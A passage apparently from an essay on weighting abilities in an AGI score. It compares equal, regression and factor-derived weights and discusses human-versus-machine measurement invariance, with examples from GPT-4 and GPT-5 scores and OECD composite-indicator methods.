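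In the three-test example, the regression method gave weights of 48/48/4% (w), while equal weights per category gave 25/25/50% (v). With w′Rv at 0.726, w′Rw at 0.916 and v′Rv at 0.738, the two totals correlate at 0.88. The correlation is high even though planning counts for 4% of one total and half of the other. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the totals rank about 16% of pairs of models in opposite orders, as they did with models P and Q.

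### Why rankings change so little

Totals agree mainly because the tests correlate positively. Suppose one analyst counts test Y twice as much as test X, and another does the reverse. If X and Y correlate at r, the two totals correlate at (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r):

| Correlation between the tests | Correlation between the totals |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the 0.80 for uncorrelated tests and credits the general result to a 1938 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks. The bottom rows matter for abilities that trade off against each other, as instruction following and next-token prediction may in language models. The choice of weights could then largely decide the ranking.

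Adding more tests makes the totals agree more closely. If two analysts each pick weights for ten tests at random between zero and some maximum, their totals will typically correlate at about 0.75 when the tests are unrelated, 0.97 when every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, and 0.99 when every pair correlates at 0.73, the average in Ilić and Gignac's data.

The ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* are a realistic example. The regression method weighted them very unevenly, but if the study's one-factor model is right, the weighted total correlates at 0.997 with a plain average. The two scores would order only 2.5% of pairs of models differently.

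*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) concludes from Wilks's theorem that weights make no difference when someone picks from the top of a ranked list. That is too strong if the leading candidates are close together. Among models whose averages have a quarter of the usual spread, the same two totals would rank roughly 10% of pairs in opposite orders. With a tenth of the spread, the figure would be about 21%. When Hardy and colleagues switched from a leaderboard's average to their general factor, the ranking changed most at the top.

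### The case for equal weights

If most weights give similar rankings, the simplest choice may be to count every test equally. Wainer (1976) argued in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that equal weights predict an outcome almost as accurately as the best possible weights.

Wainer's theorem covers k uncorrelated, standardised tests whose best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. According to the paper, using 0.5 for all of them reduces the explained variance by less than k/96 on average. The proof omits a step in the averaging, and the correct figure is k/48, or about 6% of the variance for three tests. Rozeboom notes that Laughlin published a correction in 1978. The theorem also can't cover many tests, because four uncorrelated tests with weights in that range would on average explain 108% of the variance, which is impossible. For larger batteries, the argument depends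 on Wilks's result.

A second argument for equal weights is that they cannot overfit. Weights estimated from data partly fit chance patterns and unusual cases, so they do worse on new data. Dawes compared the methods in several studies, and the table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome. The random weights were all positive. The last column shows results for regression weights on cases that the researchers had not used to estimate them.

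| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than regression weights in the two small samples and clearly worse in the large one. Dawes suggests that regression weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal weights. By that rule, fitting a separate weight to each of Maimon and colleagues' 44 tasks would take 660 to 880 models, and they had 60.

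Newman (1977) drew the opposite conclusion in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*. In Newman's simulations, equal weights beat ordinary regression only when the best weights were all positive and fairly similar and there were fewer than about 50 cases. When predictors correlate strongly, ordinary regression often gives weights that are too large or have the wrong sign. This may explain some of the odd negative weights in Ruan and colleagues' forecasting formulas. Newman also tested ridge regression, which reduces this problem by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the correlation table. It did better than ordinary regression throughout the simulations.

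Equal weights are therefore a sensible default under certain conditions:

- The analyst standardises the tests first.
- A higher score is better on every test.
- The tests correlate positively.
- The best weights are not very different from one another, or there are too few cases to estimate them well.

Most language model batteries meet the first three conditions, but the fourth is uncertain for an AGI score because there is no agreed outcome to predict. Dawes recommends equal weights in that situation too, and gives the example of graduate applicants' long-term professional development, which nobody can measure at admission. But this advice assumes that someone already knows which variables to include. Dawes considers choosing them the hard part, and proposals for an AGI score differ most in this choice.

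### Equal weights do not mean equal influence

A test on which models differ widely has more influence on their ranking than one on which they score about the same, even if both have the same weight. A test's effective weight measures this influence as the covariance between its weighted score and the total, divided by the variance of the total.

Suppose the three tests count equally in raw percentage points, and models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on A and B and 5 on C. The nominal weights are 33% each, but the effective weights are 46%, 46% and 7%. Standardising the scores changes the effective weights to 35%, 35% and 29%. A and B still have more influence because they correlate strongly with each other. Reynolds (2026) also argues, in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, that equal weights in an AGI score don't put different abilities on a common scale.

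With only two models, a test's effective weight is its share of the gap between their totals. The table shows these shares for the AGI score, using the points Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5. Each ability is worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 3% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 13% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 20% |
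| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 23% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 7% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 20% |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing account for 19 of the 30 points between the models. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed make up 30% of the score but account for none of the difference. Adding more models would change these figures, possibly by a lot.

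Effective weights also depend on a convention for dividing shared variance. When two tests correlate, they share some of the variance in the total, which the usual formula splits equally between them. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that a test's unique contribution is unambiguously defined only if the tests are uncorrelated.

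### Levels depend much more on the weights

Effective weights and correlations both describe how models compare with one another. Dawes defended the use of correlations by arguing that most social decisions involve choosing the best of several options, such as the strongest applicants. But a definition of AGI with a threshold requires a system to reach a fixed level, and two totals can correlate perfectly even if a system reaches that level on only one of them. If one total is always half the other, they rank all models identically, but a model that scores 100% on one scores 50% on the other.

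GPT-4 and GPT-5 show the difference clearly. GPT-5 scores at least as high on every ability, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. But the totals vary greatly:

| Abilities and weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten, equal weights (the published score) | 27% | 57% |
| All ten, the unequal weights from *From Checklists to Clusters* | 30% | 64% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, equal weights | 45% | 90% |
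| The same four, weights from Ilić and Gignac's first principal component | 47% | 90% |
| The other six, equal weights | 15% | 35% |

The four-ability totals illustrate roughly how an AGI score could change if an analyst took its categories from a factor study of language models. They use the four abilities that such studies mostly cover, and nobody has proposed the totals as an AGI score.

Under equal weights, leaving out six of the ten abilities raises GPT-5's total by 33 points, because those six account for 39 of the 43 points it loses on the full scale. Switching the remaining four from equal to machine-derived weights changes the total by less than one point. The choice of abilities therefore matters far more here than the choice of weights.

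Even when all ten abilities are included, weights chosen in good faith can change the score substantially. If each ability could have any weight from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total could be anywhere from 43.5% to 70.5%.

The most serious problem would arise near the AGI threshold. A model that got full marks on the four abilities and matched GPT-5 on the rest would have no long-term memory storage, but it would score 100% on the four-ability scale and so count as AGI. It would score 61% on the published scale.

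It is unclear how close current models are to that point. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are both well behind the frontier.

### Abilities on which models do not differ

Factor analysis cannot give weight to an ability on which all models score the same, because the scores have zero variance. Standardising them would mean dividing by zero, and the ability's correlations with other abilities are undefined. Unstandardised scores can be analysed, but the ability then gets a weight of exactly zero. Reynolds therefore lists adequate variation among the systems tested as a requirement for interpreting factors.

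An ability would get no weight if the models used to derive the weights all lacked it or had all mastered it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on every part of long-term memory storage, which covers linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of stories and films, and recalling things word for word after a delay. It would get no weight, yet it accounts for 10 of GPT-5's 43 missing points, more than any other ability. Both models get full marks for arithmetic, so it would get no weight either, and a new system that couldn't add would lose no points for it.

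The problem continues after the first model acquires the ability. Suppose general ability is normally distributed and models gain long-term memory storage strictly in order of ability, the most able first. Each model either has storage or doesn't. When 2% of models have it, storage correlates with general ability at about 0.35. The correlation rises to 0.80 when half have it, falls to 0.35 when 98% do, and becomes undefined when all do. Weights based on these correlations would rise and then fall as more models gained storage, although its importance for AGI would stay the same.

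An analyst could add a memory benchmark on which models do differ, but it might measure context length instead of storage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers make up for missing storage with long context windows, which let a model take in more text at once. Models with longer windows could do better on a memory test without being able to retain anything afterwards. The analyst could also set the weight by hand, but that brings back the judgement that machine-derived weights are supposed to replace.

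### Penalising gaps instead of averaging

Another option is to keep all ten abilities and change how they combine. An average lets strengths offset weaknesses. Reynolds considers this acceptable for a descriptive index, but not when a single failure would rule out the intended use. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with an average.

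*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* replaces the average with a family of means that penalise low scores to different degrees. They range from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any ability score is close to zero. The proposed score averages the results across this range. It lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (the paper's figure) to 24%.

This method makes the missing memory storage count heavily, but the exact score depends on an arbitrary choice of what replaces a zero. Some of the means can't handle zeros, so the method substitutes a tiny positive number. Substituting 1% instead would raise GPT-5's score to about 36% without any meaningful improvement in its abilities. The method also can't lower the score for a gap in an ability that the score leaves out. On the four abilities that factor studies mostly cover, GPT-5 would still score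 89%.

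## Machine-derived weights compared with human-derived categories

The designer of an AGI score has to justify both its list of abilities and their weights. Deriving both from AI systems' benchmark scores describes the systems tested, shows which benchmarks duplicate one another in those systems, and avoids assuming that abilities are related in machines as they are in people.

### When a human test means something else in a machine

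That last assumption is a serious problem for human-derived categories. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving a language model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose a test's questions and scoring by studying how a particular group of people answers, so the same score may mean something different outside that group.

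Comparing two groups therefore requires measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to an ability in the same way in both. Sühr and colleagues explain it with a linear model of a test score:

score = α + λ × ability + ε

Here λ is the loading, α is the expected score when ability is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the score. A test is invariant if people and models with the same ability have the same distribution of scores. Researchers usually check this in stages:

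- **Configural invariance:** the same tests belong to the same factors in both groups.
- **Metric invariance:** the loadings (λ) are also equal.
- **Scalar invariance:** the starting points (α) are equal too.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats direct comparisons between groups as uninterpretable without the third stage. Suppose a memory test follows the formula 50 + 10 × ability in people and 70 + 10 × ability in models, perhaps because models can still see the material. The loading is 10 in both groups, but a score of 80 corresponds to an ability of 3 in a person and 1 in a model.

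In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In the digit-span test, the models repeated nine-digit lists correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people, but reversed three-digit lists correctly only 61% of the time, against 96% for people. The digits stayed in view, so to repeat them the models only had to copy them, not remember them.

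The problem also appears in personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three language models given a human personality questionnaire tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Their answers did not show the human factor structure, though a standard measure of consistency between answers sometimes seemed acceptable. Reynolds cites a study that ranked models by their answers to human questionnaires on sexism and racism. The rankings ran opposite to those based on the models' behaviour in related tasks. Both studies concern traits and attitudes, so they are only indirect evidence about abilities.

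### Do human groupings work for models?

Hou and colleagues tested human groupings of abilities more directly, using 13 tasks from five areas of psychology: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (remembering particular events or lists), social reasoning, and metacognition (judging one's own thinking). If models' abilities fell into the same groups, a model's score on one working memory task should help predict its score on another, beyond what its general performance predicts.

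The researchers left out one family of models at a time and predicted its models' scores on each task from the first principal component of the other 12 tasks. They then added the average score on the other tasks in the same group as a predictor. This reduced the prediction error by only 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. When they tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, about 15% did at least as well.

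The researchers checked the test's sensitivity by simulating scores with groupings about as strong as those in a sample of 345 people. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5% of the random divisions matched the correct one, so the test would probably have detected groupings of that strength. However, a direct comparison on the five tasks those people had taken was inconclusive. Tasks from the same area were more closely related in people than in models, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

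This counts against assuming that human categories describe how models differ, but it doesn't support machine-derived categories either. Grouping the tasks by their correlations in the other model families improved predictions by only 0.8% (−4.1% to 11.7%), so groups derived from some models did no better in a new family than groups taken from psychology. The study tested no closed models, and only nine of its models had 27 billion parameters or more, so results could differ for frontier systems.

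Machine-derived weights also need a form of measurement invariance, because they assume that a benchmark measures the same thing in every model in the table. Sühr and colleagues doubt this. If a developer trains a model further on legal questions, its score on a law test rises, but that doesn't mean its general intelligence has risen too. The law test then measures something different in that model than in the others.

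Their argument therefore supports AI-specific tests more than weights from existing benchmarks. They want researchers to define abilities that matter in AI systems, design tests for them and try to disprove the interpretation of the results. Factor analysis is one step in that process. They also recommend experiments that are impossible with people, such as giving every model the same training before a test. A factor analysis of whatever scores are on a leaderboard leaves out most of this process.

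### The case for starting from people

The main argument for human-derived categories is that people usually define AGI by comparison with humans, though not always in the same way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* contrasts definitions based on task performance, economic substitution for workers and the efficiency of learning new skills. But if a definition requires a system to match the range of human abilities, researchers cannot determine that range by analyzing AI systems alone.

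Human categories also keep untested abilities on the list. Ryan Burnell, who led the first factor analysis of language models in 2023, is also the first author of Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, which starts from psychology and neuroscience instead of model scores. In that framework, Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties:

- perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning and memory
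- reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and inhibition)
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others.

They find large gaps in existing benchmarks for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When Google DeepMind announced the framework, Burnell and colleagues added executive functions to this list and offered $200,000 in prizes in a competition to design new tests. Half of the ten faculties therefore lacked adequate tests, and an analyst who derived categories from the benchmarks of the time could easily have missed them, with no sign that anything had been left out.

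Experts who start from human abilities also disagree about which ones to count when assessing machines. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed 10% of their AGI score. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and would instead measure it across all tasks. Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, expects human speed tests to reveal little about machines, and doubts the value of testing machines on memory for arbitrary material or on auditory perception. Speed, auditory processing and long-term memory storage together make up 30% of the AGI score.

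The lists differ partly because they had different purposes; Kyllonen was reviewing tests for a project on future work. Their differences are also easier to debate than a choice hidden in a set of benchmarks, because anyone can see that one list includes speed and another doesn't, and ask why. Still, because the lists differ, "human-derived" doesn't identify a single list of categories, let alone a single set of weights.

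Kyllonen describes further criticisms of CHC itself. It may contain more abilities than the evidence supports, and it combines recalling knowledge with producing ideas, which are quite different processes. Wendy Johnson, who helped develop a rival theory, observed that factor analysis "spits back at us only what we put into it", which applies equally to tests of people and of models.

### Human baselines without an overall total

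Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education. People and systems would get the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The tasks would be private so developers could not train on them, and an independent third party would check the tasks and the results.

For each faculty, the evaluator would calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. The result is an unweighted profile of ten percentiles. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample.

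Requiring every score to be above the median avoids the need for weights, but the standard is demanding. If people's scores on the ten faculties were normally distributed and correlated at 0.6, roughly as broad human abilities are, only about 13% of people would be above the median on all ten. A system would also fail by falling short on any one faculty, so scoring slightly below the median in attention would count against it as much as having no memory at all, although its profile would show the difference.

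Burnell and colleagues mention combining the task scores within a faculty with a simple aggregate or with item response theory, which they think could be more robust. They also ask evaluators to report the uncertainty from poor tasks, from tests that don't isolate the intended faculty, and from systems that answer differently each time.

Measurement invariance matters here too, but how much depends on the claim. A fair comparison on certain memory tasks is enough to say that a system outperforms 70% of people on those tasks, but saying that its memory is better than 70% of people's requires the tasks to represent memory equally well in people and in the system. Burnell and colleagues partly avoid the problem by focusing on what a system can do rather than how it does it, though this leaves open whether the system would do equally well on other memory tasks.

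For people, a few tests can often stand in for a broad ability because the correlations are well established. For example, someone with a large vocabulary usually understands difficult texts. If that correlation is weaker in models, an evaluator has to test reading directly. Doubts about invariance are therefore a reason to use more varied tests in each human category, but not necessarily to abandon the category.

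### What a weight should express

A weight can express how much a test has in common with the other tests, how important an ability is, or how well it predicts an outcome. These can differ greatly, as long-term memory storage shows:

| Meaning of the weight | How to set it | Weight for long-term memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variance | Correlations between tests | None while every model lacks it |
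| Importance | A judgement based on the definition of AGI | 10% in the AGI score |
| Predictive value | Results on a chosen task or job | Unknown until some models have it; then it depends on the task |

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) deals with the same problem in country rankings, which combine measures such as patents and years of schooling. It warns that weights from principal component or factor analysis only correct for overlap between measures and do not show how important each measure is.

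The handbook illustrates the method with eight measures of technology in 23 countries. The measure for universities gets 16% of the weight with principal components, but 2% with maximum likelihood, another way of estimating the same kind of factors. The importance of universities to a country's technology doesn't depend on the statistical method, so the two weights can't both measure it.

In a weighted average, the weights determine how much of one ability makes up for a lack of another. In the three-test example, the regression method gave planning about one-thirteenth of the weight of each knowledge test. A model that fell by one standard deviation on a knowledge test would have to improve by about 13 standard deviations on planning to keep the same total. That weighting may be reasonable for estimating a common factor, but few people would accept it as a measure of planning's value.

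The strongest argument for machine-derived weights is that they can account for redundancy between measures, but the OECD advises caution even there. In one of its examples, the share of firms that use the internet correlated at 0.88 with the share that have a website. An analyst could treat the two as duplicates or as different aspects of adopting technology. The choice depends on what the index is supposed to cover, so it can't be made from the correlation alone. Similarly, two benchmarks could correlate highly across today's models while testing abilities that a definition of AGI treats as separate.

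### Scores with a common cause and scores made of parts

Whether shared variance is a sensible basis for weights depends on whether the total score is reflective or formative. A reflective score estimates a single underlying cause of the test results, while a formative score is defined by its parts.

A score combined from several thermometers in a room is reflective, meaning that the temperature causes all the readings. The readings should therefore agree, and removing one thermometer doesn't change what the others measure. The best weights depend on accuracy, so a thermometer whose typical error is half as large as another's should get four times the weight. The unobserved components model in the OECD handbook similarly gives noisier measures less weight.

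A decathlon total is formative, meaning that its ten events define it, even if results in the javelin and the 1,500 metres are unrelated. Removing the javelin would change what the total means. An event's low correlation with the others is no reason to give it less weight, because it adds something they don't cover.

Factor-based weights suit a set of tests that all measure the same thing, like several thermometers in one room. In a composite like the decathlon, which combines different abilities, they give the least weight to the events least correlated with the rest. The AGI score resembles the decathlon because Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by versatility, and a system without long-term memory is less versatile however well it does elsewhere. Factor-based weights fit Gignac and Szodorai's definition much better, because it treats AGI as the variance that tests share.

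A high score on a measure of general ability doesn't show that a system has every ability in the definition, even if the ten abilities have a common cause. GPT-5 did well on knowledge and mathematics but had no long-term memory storage. Someone who believes in a single general ability could still reply that the ten abilities are not independent, and that a good measure of their common cause would be more informative than an average.

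A total can also combine both kinds of score. Several memory tests can be treated as imperfect measures of one memory ability, while the total is defined by memory, reasoning and the other categories. Factor analysis would then help to weight tests within each category, and the definition would set the weights between categories.

### Separate roles for a taxonomy, a factor model and a decision

Reynolds draws a similar distinction for CHC, which can organise a set of tests even if AI systems don't share the human pattern of correlations. This answers part of the measurement invariance objection, because using human categories as a checklist requires much less evidence than using them to explain how models work.

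The table sets out the roles that Reynolds distinguishes and the evidence each needs:

| Role | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Do the tests cover the intended abilities? | An argument about content |
| Factor model | How do scores vary together? | Scores from a defined group of systems |
| Measure of an ability | Does the score represent that ability? | Evidence about how systems do the tasks, and relations with other tests and outcomes |
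| Predictor | Does the score predict a particular result? | Tests on new systems and the relevant tasks |
| Basis for a decision | Is the system good enough for this use? | Consequences, alternatives and limits on acceptable failure |

Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor that describes how the language models they tested differed. This doesn't show that the CHC categories are the right ones for machines, especially since their planned four-ability factor model failed. It also doesn't show that the same factor will describe later systems or predict how well they do a job.

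Reynolds gives an example of a failure that strengths elsewhere should not offset. A hypothetical law firm requires, among other things, that every citation in a finished memo be traceable. No weight in an average would express that rule, so the firm would need a separate condition. An AGI definition could likewise require a minimum level of long-term memory as well as a high total score.

To inform the firm's decision, Reynolds recommends testing the whole system, including the lawyers' review, on the firm's own requests. Good results could justify a narrow use without showing that the system has general reasoning ability. An organisation choosing a tool usually has better evidence than AGI weights, which limits the practical importance of the argument about them. The weights matter more when a company or regulator relies on the claim that a system is AGI, or when a contract depends on it.

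### Measuring generality in one system

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, instead look at the pattern of one system's successes. They call a system general if it does consistently well on easy problems and fails mainly on hard ones. A pocket calculator is general at multiplication even though it fails on very large numbers. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be general, because its failures would not depend on difficulty.

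An average cannot show this difference. Suppose one system solves the 50 easiest tasks out of 100, and another solves all 50 language tasks and nothing else. Both score 50%. If each answer is right or wrong, the variance of a system's results is:

variance = accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

This gives 0.25 for both systems. The difference appears only when the analyst arranges the tasks by difficulty. The first system succeeds up to a certain difficulty and fails beyond it, while the second fails on some easy tasks as well as hard ones.

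Once the difficulties are known, such a measure doesn't need correlations across models. It would also register an ability that every model lacked, as long as the battery included easy tests of it. However, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo estimate the difficulties from the results of many AI systems, and acknowledge that their indicators can change with the systems and problems included. Using human results instead would remove the dependence on other models but would bring back a human sample.

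A task's difficulty for people can also differ from its difficulty for machines, as reversing three digits shows. This difference may be an advantage for a definition based on people, since a system that fails at things most people find easy should look less general. But generality alone isn't enough for AGI, because a system can be general but weak. Burnell and colleagues likewise want systems to be both highly capable and highly general.

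### Scales based on what tasks demand

Evaluators could also rate how much of each ability a task requires. Suppose experts rate planning tasks from 1 to 5, and a system completes 95% of tasks at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 15% at level 4. Its planning score could be 3, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Adding stronger or weaker models wouldn't change that score. A system that failed even the simplest memory tasks would score zero on memory, even if every other system failed them too, whereas factor analysis can't detect an ability on which all systems score the same.

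Kyllonen describes the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, which covers more than 950 occupations and 52 abilities. Eight analysts rate each occupation on how important each ability is and what level of it is required. The distinction is useful for an AGI score because a job may depend on an ability but require only a modest level of it. Importance would inform the ability's weight, and level would inform its pass mark.

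Kyllonen suggests that experts could rate machine capabilities in a similar way. One objection is that the raters would still be using a human-derived list and judging what people need to do a task, while a machine might do the same task differently. Researchers could check for this by testing whether a system's success falls steadily as the rated demand rises. If it doesn't, the scale describes that system poorly. Even a good scale wouldn't determine how to weight the abilities against each other, though ratings of importance could supply the weights for a particular occupation.

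### A division of labour

The two sources can also do different jobs, with human categories determining what the score covers and factor analysis checking the tests. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the abilities from the definition of AGI, using human taxonomies to look for omissions.
2. Give people and AI systems several different tests of each ability.
3. Look for near-duplicates in the scores of many unrelated models, and average them if their content also overlaps.
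4. Set the weights between abilities by an openly stated judgement, and publish the separate scores with the total.

This would stop a category from gaining weight just because it contained many similar tests. The weights between categories would also stay the same when the factors changed, so the release of other models wouldn't change a model's total.

The results of Hou and colleagues suggest a difficulty with this plan, since models' scores on tests in the same human category may not correlate. In that case, the evaluator could report those tests separately and add more of them, because a single score for the category would hide what the system can and can't do. But low correlations wouldn't justify dropping the category if the definition of AGI requires all the skills in it.

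Conversely, two categories can correlate so highly that they look like one. Keeping both categories means counting their shared part twice, but merging them could hide that a later system has one ability without the other. For a definition that requires both abilities, double counting seems easier to accept.

The fourth step relies openly on judgement. According to the OECD's handbook, all weights are essentially value judgements, whichever method produces them. Choosing shared variance as the basis for weights is one such judgement. The OECD still considers composite scores legitimate if their makers state their aims and explain the whole process.

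One of the handbook's methods would suit an AGI score quite well. Each expert on a panel distributes 100 points among the measures, and the averages become the weights. The handbook recommends this method for at most 10 to 12 measures, and the AGI score has ten abilities. The panel should have broad knowledge of the subject. For example, a biodiversity index needs experts on biodiversity, not only on birds. For an index that combines economic, social and environmental goals, the handbook suggests that ordinary voters should decide how much weight each goal gets.

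The choice of panel matters for AGI because the verdict could affect regulation and company valuations. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore asks who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. Weights preferred by a developer who gains from them are a weaker basis for a public standard than weights chosen by people without that interest, although the developer's gain does not make the weights wrong.
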